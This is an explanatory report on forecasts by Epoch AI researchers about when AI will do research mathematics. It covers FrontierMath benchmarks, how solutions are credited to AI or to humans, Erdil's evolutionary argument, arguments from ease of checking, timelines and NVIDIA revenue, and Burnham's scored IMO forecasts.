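# Epoch AI researchers' forecasts of when AI will do research mathematics

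## The forecasters, and what counts as doing research mathematics

Epoch AI is a research institute that has collected data on artificial intelligence (AI) and studied the technology's direction since 2022. It also builds benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Its best-known benchmarks, the FrontierMath series, are about mathematics. Several of its present and former researchers have published forecasts of when AI will do research mathematics, meaning finding and proving results that nobody knew before. Some gave probabilities or years, and some made bets. The forecasts disagree, partly because the researchers have different views of AI and partly because "doing research mathematics" can mean several things, which AI may achieve at different times.

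Much of this writing appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter. Its essays are shorter and more opinionated than Epoch's reports. The views and probabilities in them are the individual writers' own, and Epoch does not necessarily endorse them.

Five forecasters matter most here. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch and was its associate director. Ege Erdil was a researcher there and wrote many of the newsletter's early essays. In April 2025 they and a colleague, Matthew Barnett, announced that they were leaving to start a company, Mechanize. Besiroglu and Erdil made their forecasts before that month while at Epoch, and their later ones as founders of Mechanize, wherever they were published. Jaime Sevilla, another co-founder of Epoch, is its director. Greg Burnham works on the mathematics benchmarks and has written many of Epoch's essays on AI and mathematics. Yafah Edelman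 has worked on Epoch's data about trends in AI.

Mechanize sells training environments, which are automatically graded simulated tasks that AI companies use to train their models in software and office work. Its founders therefore have a commercial interest in what people believe about automation, but that interest does not clearly favour early forecasts. The company benefits when customers think AI can take over a job, and also when they think AI still needs a lot of training to do so.

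Epoch has financial ties to OpenAI, whose models it tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, a benchmark of hard problems with known answers, and has exclusive access to most of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI holds all 290 problems of Tiers 1–3 with the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. If having the solutions helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on those problems than on the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro did so on Tiers 1–3 (52% against 42%) but did worse on Tier 4 (25% against 55%), and neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch alone owns a newer collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it produced with support from the funder Schmidt Sciences. But Epoch sells access to the programs that check the answers, and it names OpenAI as the only buyer so far.

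### Five different achievements

A claim that AI will "do mathematics" by some year may refer to any of these:

- Solving contest problems. The usual yardstick is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six proof problems for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached its gold-medal standard in mid-2025.
- Answering research-level questions with known answers. A specialist has already found the answer, and the AI has to find it again.
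- Settling one open problem, that is, a question that no one had answered when it was put to the AI.
- Producing top-journal papers repeatedly and without guidance. Besiroglu has a bet on this with the mathematician Daniel Litt, and the standard is a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals.
- Replacing mathematicians. AI would also have to choose the questions, build theories, judge other people's work and explain results, well enough and cheaply enough that nobody needs a person for it.

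Answering research-level questions and solving open problems can be very different achievements, as a pair of prompts from January 2026 illustrates. For each unsolved problem in its new collection, Epoch also wrote a warm-up, a variant with a known solution. One warm-up asks for a polynomial of degree 22 whose symmetries form a group called M22, and the real problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23, in almost the same words. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reported at the launch that GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups but showed little promise on the open versions, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. A forecaster who correctly predicted when AI would answer research-level questions would have been wrong to give the same date for solving open problems, though the gap turned out to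 be months rather than decades.

Solving an open problem is still some way from routinely producing good papers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000 and the share of the 372 with full solutions at 63%, which means the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted. Human mathematicians also fail at most of what they try, so this rate alone doesn't count much against the model, but it does make a list of successes a poor guide to how an AI will do on the next problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, raised this objection to announced solutions in general. When they gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems at $300 apiece, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%.

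A paper also needs more than a correct proof. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026, all with human solutions of at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, with no human input. But the expert reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers and judged exposition generally weak. An editor at a selective journal would send such papers back, though the faults are fixable and citation had improved since the previous round.

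Replacement is harder to define, because people disagree about what mathematicians are for. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard stressed understanding over calculation. He can reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million without a calculator, because two odd numbers cannot have an even product. If the purpose of the profession is that kind of understanding, a machine that supplies theorems leaves some of the work undone. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, raises the possibility that mathematicians will become obsolete, like the clerks, known as computers, who once did calculations by hand.

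### How significant is a solved problem?

Open problems range from curiosities to questions that have shaped whole fields, so a forecast about "an open problem" needs a scale. FrontierMath: Open Problems provides one with four tiers. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three (Litt, Thomas Bloom and Dan Romik) reviews them for interest. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) lists two of the collection's purposes as tracking significance and providing a "denominator" for AI's successes.

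| Tier | What Epoch means by it | Example from the January 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, with serious work by two or more independent teams; linked to wider questions but no large programme's priority | A graph that proves a lower bound on a certain Ramsey number |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be content if a typical paper of theirs dealt with problems like this; few outside the subfield would notice | A family of surfaces in characteristic 3 with arbitrarily many singular points |
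| Major advance | A typical number theorist or graph theorist, say, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution | A polynomial with symmetry group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to hear of it; a contender for the year's best results | An algorithm that decides whether changing a single crossing can untie a knot |

The tier names can mislead readers who compare them with the Annals standard, because an AI could clear the third tier without writing an Annals-quality paper. M23, for example, was a "major advance", but survey respondents in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* estimated that a solution would take an expert 3 to 12 months and be published in a strong specialty journal.

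Every problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer. This works when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. Some problems ask for a single object, such as a polynomial. Others ask for a construction that works for every whole number. For these, the AI submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers too large for brute search and for which nobody has a construction. Epoch AI gives each new flagship model four tries per problem, with a Python tool, a command line, web search and up to a million tokens (word fragments) of output per try. After a mathematician confirms a solution, Epoch retires the problem, because later models could look up the answer. Epoch therefore reports no percentage score for individual models.

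The pilot had 14 problems. Epoch expanded the set to 50 on 31 July 2026 and has since withdrawn one because it lost confidence that a small enough counterexample exists. At least three problems were solved that summer: M23; a matrix problem described below; and a question about the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers, a "solid result" that David Turturean settled mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro. Some of the problems may never be solved, because Epoch roughly guesses that 10% to 40% have no solution that a verifier could accept.

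The need for a verifier also limits the set to problems whose solutions a program can check. As Romik pointed out in the board's comments, a program can check a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, but Epoch's verifiers cannot check a proof of it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's Claude models. That proof, the largest result of the year, therefore falls outside the scale. Bloom said in the same comments that solving the whole set would put AI at or past the frontier for a certain type of question, but that finding concrete constructions is only part of research.

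Ratings can also change after the fact. The first problem solved came from Will Brian, who had conjectured the answer with Paul Larson in 2019. It asked for larger examples of hypergraphs, networks whose links may join more than two points, that avoid a certain pattern. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed it, called it exciting, and planned to write it up for publication. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced it as a solved problem of the "moderately interesting" tier. In Epoch's own tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the problem in two of four tries and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in one, so the first solution was not a fluke of prompting. Three earlier models failed every time.

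On 31 July Epoch removed the problem because it was not notable enough, regardless of what the AI had done, according to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. That is plausible, since the conjecture dates from 2019 and fails the ten-year rule in the table, though Epoch did not cite the rule. A forecaster who had counted the solution in spring would have had to stop counting it in August, even though the mathematics had not changed.

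### Who solved it?

Epoch had more trouble with autonomy than with significance. It had warned in its launch announcement that collaborations would need case-by-case judgement, and that an AI solution would be more meaningful if the AI had supplied more of the conceptual work. Two such cases came up within two days in August 2026.

The first case was the group M23. The symmetries of a polynomial are the ways of shuffling its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them with rational coefficients, and they form the polynomial's Galois group. The inverse Galois problem is whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients. In the 1980s mathematicians showed this for 25 of the 26 "sporadic" simple groups, the building blocks that belong to no infinite family. Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found a polynomial for the last one, M23, in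 *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*. They picked a branching pattern for which theory allows exactly seven curves, computed them numerically, and found that one has a version with rational coefficients. They had no conceptual explanation for this luck.

The six authors began work at a workshop on AI and number theory in late May and dated their paper 8 August. They used two Claude models and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches and devise computational strategies. They wrote the text themselves and verified the final results with ordinary algebra software. On 11 August Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans. At the time, Epoch credited AI only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's, and it relied on authors' accounts. One of the six had said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning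 are not clear."

The next day Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix of order *n* is an *n* × *n* grid of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every order divisible by 4, and 668 had been the smallest undecided case for about twenty years. The announcement covered all twelve undecided orders below 2000. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) confirmed all twelve in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*.

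Checking the matrices takes one multiplication, but it doesn't show who had the ideas, and the announcement did not explain the method. Egan and colleagues worked backwards from the matrices and found that the one of order 668 consists of a border around an array built from four sequences of 166 signs each. The search therefore had to settle 664 free signs instead of all 446,224 entries. A person or a model had to choose that structure and a way to search it. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) was delighted by the result and thought the only convincing complaint was the missing explanation. He quotes Alpöge crediting "weekend fun" with two people "and of course claude". Later papers credit Claude differently. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes three people "assisted by Claude", while *A computational framework for multidimensional loop-cocyclic Hadamard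 matrices* (2026) cites Claude as a co-author.

Epoch provisionally credited the matrix to AI, unless the team reported that humans had contributed significantly to the core ideas. This looks odd beside the M23 ruling, in which Epoch credited humans after the authors described their collaboration in some detail, since the Hadamard team described almost nothing. A rule that relies on authors' testimony will produce such results, and companies and academics have different reasons for describing the work one way or the other.

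On 16 September Epoch added a third label, "human + AI", for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously, and applied it to several existing entries. One was the Hadamard problem, which a paper citing Epoch's page as of September lists as provisionally solved by AI–human collaboration. The last status named for M23 in Epoch's change log is "solved by humans". But the log does not list the relabelled problems, so M23 may be among them, and the authors' account would fit the new label well.

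Epoch suggests that anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer should count "human + AI" as AI. That rule suits a forecast about whether AI will be indispensable to a discovery, but it is too generous for one about AI working without guidance. Mixed cases are becoming common. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Tara Abrishami found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

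## Why mathematics was expected to be automated early

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argued that AI will master research mathematics early, even though people find it very hard. He started from the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to build machines that reason formally than machines that see and move as well as people do, although people find reasoning harder. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had far longer to perfect sight and movement than reasoning. Erdil thought this explanation captured something important but was incomplete, and he tried to fill in the missing steps.

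### Erdil's argument from evolution

The argument begins with the size of the genome. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and describing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. At two bits per base it is closer to 750 megabytes, but even then the description of the brain is more than 100,000 times larger. Genes therefore cannot set the strength of each connection. They can set the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. This seems sound, though it allows for a fair amount of inborn skill, because a short set of instructions can produce a large, regular pattern.

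If the brain learns within a lifetime, we can estimate how much computation its learning takes. The brain has 100 trillion connections, each firing 1 to 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. That makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ by the age of 30 (about 10⁹ seconds). The leading AI systems of 2024 already matched or exceeded this, and they learned from far more data than any person encounters in a lifetime. Erdil attributes differences in performance to computation, data and algorithms. Since AI was not behind on the first two, he concluded that the brain's remaining lead must come from better algorithms.

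This is reasoning by elimination, so "algorithms" covers anything the other two factors fail to explain. Some of the brain's lead could come from the quality of its data. A child who pushes a cup off a table and watches it break has run a small experiment, and counting words or bytes doesn't capture how that differs from reading about broken cups.

Erdil then argued that the brain's algorithms should be best at skills that are old and that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Natural selection is slow. Even in laboratory bacteria, resistance to an antibiotic can take hundreds of generations to become common. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old too, but an animal gains little by being good at it when others of its species are bad at it. The general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for natural selection to have refined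 it much.

He acknowledged that the argument assumes evolution still had room to improve the design, when it might have found the best one early. His evidence that it had not was AI's poor performance on some tasks, which he did not consider decisive. Using this evidence is also partly circular, because the argument is meant to explain AI's poor performance at seeing and moving.

Nobody can directly measure how strongly natural selection acted on a skill, so Erdil proposed as a proxy the gap between typical and outstanding people with the same amount of training. Long selection should leave people closely matched, so a wide gap suggests that the skill evolved recently. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, a gap that doesn't occur in metabolic efficiency. The link between long selection and small gaps would also explain why the paradox is surprising, since the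 tasks we call easy are the ones almost everyone does well, and evolution worked on those longest. Erdil offered the gap as one signal among many, and his evidence about researchers was anecdotal. Large gaps can have other causes, such as early encouragement or small advantages that build on each other over a career.

He concluded that AI would take over the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science relatively early. He expected the same for software engineering, novels, music, digital art and much of senior management. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later because it needs dexterity. The only obstacle he named for mathematics and science was a shortage of good data, which he thought developers could probably overcome by paying people to write more and by generating some artificially.

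The argument concerns only the order in which AI will automate tasks, so it is consistent with AI doing research mathematics in 2026 and plumbing in 2035, or research mathematics in 2060 and plumbing in 2090.

### Weaknesses of the paradox

Nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox, though it is often repeated as fact. A test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and look for a pattern. Discussions of the paradox usually draw on tasks that AI researchers find interesting, which are mostly easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. They leave out tasks like noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, and predicting share prices, which is hard for both. A sample chosen this way will show an inverse relationship between human and AI difficulty even if there is none across tasks in general.

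This objection weakens the popular slogan more than Erdil's version. He explicitly rejected the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated, and he based his ordering of tasks on evolutionary history and the supply of data. But his examples come from the same short list of well-known tasks, so they can't test his version either.

Computer vision is an awkward case for Erdil. Recognising objects is among the oldest and most useful skills, yet AI improved at it dramatically around 2012, long before it could do any research mathematics. Erdil can fairly reply that developers had huge numbers of photographs to train on, since he also expects AI to come sooner to tasks with abundant data. But he never says how much data makes up for how much evolution, so his account fits early success at an old skill as easily as late success.

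A deeper objection is that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. Moravec himself thought that deliberate reasoning works only because much older knowledge of the physical world supports it. The reasoning programs of the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks but failed in less tidy settings. If reasoning depends on older skills, its recent evolution is weak evidence about how hard it is to build. The mathematical results of 2026 largely answer this objection for mathematics, because the AI that produced them still struggled with simple physical jobs. They are weaker evidence about law or business, where problems are rarely so well defined. They also don't show that evolution explains why mathematics was automated early, since there are at least two other explanations.

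### Cheap checking and no laboratories

One reason is that mathematics is easy to check. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, which Jacob Hilton wrote after AI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, points out that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Board games and video games are also scored automatically, and researchers needed relatively little effort to build AI that beats every human at them.

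Human-written problems and solutions can improve a model only up to a point, because to surpass people it needs feedback on solutions that people could not have produced. Hilton thought two additions would be enough, given sufficient scale. The first was a way to automatically generate problems that gradually get harder and are varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about. The second was a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step.

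He considered it a serious possibility that AI would be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics within four to eight years, meaning that it could prove or disprove within a couple of hours anything for which a human mathematician could have found a proof in about ten years. He expected most office work to lag, perhaps by two to five years or more, because feedback on it is slow, expensive or a matter of opinion. His forecast deliberately ignored the possibility that AI would speed up AI research.

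Readers of Hilton's essay raised two good objections. One was that the IMO systems had probably learned to judge proofs in ordinary language, without translating them into a formal language. If that keeps working at higher levels, the same training should help in other fields where checking is fairly easy, and mathematics would have less of a head start. The other was that mathematicians may lack ideas about what to prove more than they lack proofs, and no program can mark a choice of question as right or wrong.

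The second reason is that mathematics needs no laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, expected mathematics and software to benefit particularly from AI because they have fewer experimental bottlenecks and because developers can train models on realistic tasks entirely on a computer. In medicine, by contrast, any drug that completes clinical trials and wins approval by 2030 was already in development when the report came out, however capable AI becomes.

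This helps explain how quickly a capable AI could produce results, but it explains less about how AI becomes capable. The report also listed obstacles unrelated to laboratories. Some specialities have only a handful of relevant papers, and mathematicians publish finished proofs without the false starts and corrections that would show a model how they reached them. AI could also produce more results than people can check, unless writing proofs in a formal language becomes much more common.

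All three explanations imply that theorem proving would be automated early, so AI's success at it doesn't favor one over the others. They have different implications for other tasks. The entries below follow from each explanation's premises, but outside the first row, most are not forecasts its author made.

| Task | Evolution (Erdil) | Cheap checking (Hilton) | No laboratory (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
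| Proving or refuting a stated conjecture | Early | Early | Early |
| Choosing questions and building theories | Early, given enough data | Later, since no program can score the result | No experiments to wait for |
| Philosophy | Early, given enough data | Later | No experiments to wait for |
| Fast video games | Later, since they need sight and quick reactions | Early, since the game keeps score | No experiments to wait for |
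| Laboratory biology | Reasoning early, handling equipment later | Later, since feedback is slow and costly | Later |

For forecasts about mathematicians, the second row matters most. On the evolutionary account, choosing good questions is an abstract, recent skill that varies widely among people, so AI should not find it much harder than proving things. If the explanation is instead ease of checking, AI could prove nearly anything it is given and still depend on people to decide what is worth proving. The fact that mathematics needs no laboratory doesn't settle the matter, though the Epoch report separately mentions open-ended problems as a difficulty.

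Software offers a partial test of whether evolutionary age or ease of checking better explains which tasks AI does well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI as much stronger on software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on such tasks even when they would take a person years. Ease of checking can explain this gap, but evolutionary age can't, because all programming is equally recent. However, the forecast also excluded tasks that need much original thinking, so originality may account for some of the gap. The First Proof results from October 2026 also fit the checking explanation, since the proofs were mostly correct but the exposition, which is harder to mark automatically, was weak. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*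 lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting when AI will match people generally.

On this evidence, the ease of checking results explains the uneven progress better than evolution does. Erdil's argument is still useful because it gave a reason to expect early success at mathematics before much had been observed.

### Why present abilities can mislead

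In early 2025 AI could solve difficult set problems but had produced little new mathematics. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, criticised the kind of reasoning that would conclude from this that research was a long way off. Earlier accounts of AI's abilities had soon become outdated. An influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne tied what computers could do to what a programmer could set out in rules, and deep learning proved it wrong within a decade. Later writers described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before it began to write and draw. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities mentioned neither programming nor mathematics.

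Erdil's main current example was the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of work exposed to language models and assumed that automating 23% of it would be worthwhile, which gives 4.6% of all work. In his calculation, the cost of that work falls by about 15%, so its productivity rises by nearly 18%, and 18% of 4.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil thought this reasonable for a slightly better version of existing chatbots, but objected that it ignores tasks AI cannot yet do at all, where he expected most of the economic gains.

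For such tasks Erdil preferred to reason from the brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation and data is enough if the algorithm is good. Developers already had the computation and, for most tasks, the data. To estimate when they might find the algorithm, he compared the computation used on AI so far, between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, with a physical upper limit of 10⁴⁵ on what evolution could have used. He treated every power of ten in that range as equally likely to be the amount needed to find it. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers, giving a 16% to 20% chance of success. Erdil took 20% and halved it to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considered this too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

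The 10% estimate is weak because it spreads the odds evenly, which is reasonable only without evidence favoring one possibility over another. The advice about method is more useful, though Erdil acknowledged its limits. He thought that once AI could do a task at some minimal level, extrapolating from past progress was often a more reliable way to predict how fast it would improve. He also applied the evolutionary argument to science again. Other researchers had treated a job's need for scientific skills as protection against language models, but he thought it made the job more exposed to AI in general.

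### Why the rest need not follow soon

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, meaning that AI can do every job that people can do from a computer. He gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten years. He did not conclude that AI able to do the work of research mathematicians would soon do everyone else's.

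Moravec's paradox was one of his reasons. If AI first masters the tasks that suit it best, its advantage over people should shrink as it moves on to others. He wrote that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research with OpenAI's Deep Research tool. He therefore expected AI to need at least as much computation as the brains of the workers it replaced. He estimated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second, roughly ten times the capacity of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, around one two-thousandth of the capacity of all human brains.

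Erdil also estimated when the revenue of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, would match the world's wages for remote work, which he put at about $20 trillion a year. With exponential growth, this would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 the company's annualised revenue had grown almost linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold.

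Finally, he doubted that AI would speed up its own development enough to overturn these trends. Researchers do more than write code and reason abstractly, and progress in AI software also depends on experiments that need chips and data. He gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, software progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

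The main reply is that AI companies can speed up progress without automating everything, by first using their best systems on AI research, where they have the most expertise and data and the strongest motive. A small number of very fast, very capable AI researchers could matter more than millions of average office workers, and the systems they built would make the remaining jobs easier to automate. Erdil's revenue threshold may also be too high, because AI companies would probably collect only part of the value they create. If they kept a tenth of $20 trillion, the target would be $2 trillion. In April 2025 their combined revenue was around $20 billion a year and tripling annually. At that pace, it would reach the target in late 2029.

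The reply had some support by late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. A twofold speed-up is still far from the tenfold one that Erdil doubted, and it does not show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

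NVIDIA's revenue has grown faster than Erdil expected. It reached $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. That is about $463 billion a year, which would have to grow 43-fold to reach $20 trillion. If revenue kept doubling at the same pace, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, slightly ahead of the exponential path that Erdil thought too optimistic. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put growth over the previous quarter at 20%. That added about $77 billion to annualised revenue in three months, nearly four times the increase on his linear path.

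That rules out a straight line for the past year, but not the slowdown Erdil predicted. On his middle path, the next doubling would take about 17 months instead of 12. The company's forecast of about $130 billion for the following quarter implies growth of 12%, which would be a slowdown if accurate. Chip sales are also an imperfect measure of automation, because they reflect what buyers hope to earn as well as what AI already does. People who expect much faster progress also use revenue as evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted it as one way to forecast when AI will take over coding, though they preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers.

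Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, now expects automation sooner than he did. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median for "full automation" as 2040. That is about five years earlier than his April 2025 forecast if the term still refers to remote work, and a larger change if it includes physical work. He also put the chance of a software-driven explosion in AI progress at 10–20% over the next three years, having previously given about 10% for a decade. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any game on the online games shop Steam, and robots that do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right about the robots, mathematics will still have been automated before the simplest physical tasks, but not long before.

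## What mathematics benchmarks were taken to show

Erdil advised extrapolating from past progress once AI can do a task at some minimal level. In mathematics that record consists largely of test scores, so a forecaster has to decide how much a score on one test indicates about harder work. Burnham has estimated this numerically more than once, beginning with a school contest.

### The 2025 Olympiad

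Shortly before the July 2025 IMO, Epoch AI (2025) published Burnham's forecasts for two kinds of system. Google's AlphaProof does only mathematics and writes its proofs in Lean. With help from a separate geometry program, it had solved four of the six IMO problems in 2024. Large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems trained on text, had done less well. The best public ones could solve two of the six problems from that year's US olympiad, which has the same format and similar difficulty. Burnham thought they lagged because their training relied on problems with short answers, whereas IMO judges mark proofs.

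Burnham also doubted that a medal would mean much. AlphaProof's most celebrated success in 2024 was problem 6, which almost no contestant solved, but its proof was a long, tedious case-by-case argument. It failed on both combinatorics problems, which seemed to require creativity. Burnham had given one of these to o4-mini-high, a leading LLM, 100 times without success. He was therefore watching for signs of creativity, which he thought unlikely.

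| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold, if Google releases its results | 70% | Google announced results from an LLM instead | Cannot be scored |
| AlphaProof impresses with its creativity, on the same condition | 5% | As above | Cannot be scored |
| At least one LLM solves three problems | 60% | LLMs from Google and OpenAI each solved five | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |
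| An LLM gives a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | Both LLMs solved problem 3 | (1 − 0.05)² = 0.90 |

The last column is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and the two forecasts average 0.53. Forecasting 50% for both would have scored 0.25. The 60% forecast may deserve a worse score, because Burnham added that three problems would bring a bronze or silver medal, and the LLMs won gold. If he meant to rule gold out, its score rises to 0.36 and the average to 0.63.

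Two forecasts about one contest are a tiny sample, and events with a 5% chance do happen. The 70% forecast also has some indirect support, because Burnham said his reasoning about AlphaProof applied broadly to systems built to write formal proofs, and such a system from the company Harmonic solved the same five problems.

Burnham responded to the result in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), arguing that the exam had been unusually lopsided. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of that year's six problems at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hard ones, but this one, rated 25, could be solved by the obvious approach of substituting values such as prime numbers. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Neither LLM solved problem 6, the only hard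 one. The contest therefore showed that AI could solve medium problems but not a very hard one, which was already known.

This is a persuasive account of what people could learn from the medal. It also supports one of the two parts of the 5% forecast, since Burnham found nothing creative in the proofs, though he was judging his own prediction. But it does not justify the 5% figure. He had named problems 3 and 6 by their position on the paper, with no minimum difficulty, so the forecast had to allow for an easy year. Chen's ratings cover the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024. In one of them, at least five of the six problems were rated 25 or less, so at least one of problems 3 and 6 must have been that easy. That is a base rate of 4%, which leaves one percentage point for all the other ways an LLM might have succeeded.

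MathArena, a project that tests LLMs on contest problems, gave the 2025 paper to models released before the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one of four tries, picking its best answer from 32 drafts each time. Burnham cited this result to show that the gold-medal systems were nothing new, but it also shows that his forecast was wrong partly because he had underestimated what existing models could do with more computation.

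He did credit the experimental LLMs with one real accomplishment, which was producing five complete proofs in ordinary language, with a single submission per problem and no program able to check their work. He classed this as reliability rather than a new capability. Reliability may have been the better clue to how AI would do at research, because a long proof with one gap is usually worth little.

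### FrontierMath Tiers 1–4

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a much harder test. Over 60 mathematicians wrote hundreds of unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object that a program can check against the known answer, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and in 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems.

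None of the six leading models in the first test solved more than 2% of the problems, even with plenty of thinking time and the ability to run code. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and said they seemed to be at a different level from IMO problems. It was natural to conclude that an AI able to solve them would be close to doing research.

By October 2025 a single run of GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Burnham asked how much more then-current models could solve with more tries. He used pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N separate tries. Some earlier work had found that pass@N rises by a constant amount each time N doubles, so if that trend continued, a model would solve every problem given enough tries.

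GPT-5 did not follow that pattern. Its score rose from 29% with one try to 35% with two, then to 39%, 43%, 45% and finally 46% with 32. Each doubling added about one percentage point less than the one before, so Burnham expected perhaps another half point from 64 tries and little after that. As a check, he ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them.

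Burnham then pooled all 127 of Epoch's runs, which came from several developers' models. Together they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems, except for ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 that no other system had, probably because it alone could search the web. To estimate a ceiling, Burnham added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, bringing the total to 64%. He had no good way to estimate the gain from rerunning the remaining models, so he assumed it would match ChatGPT Agent's 6 points, which brought the total to 70%. He allowed another 10% for faulty problems, leaving 20% that he thought were probably out of reach for current models.

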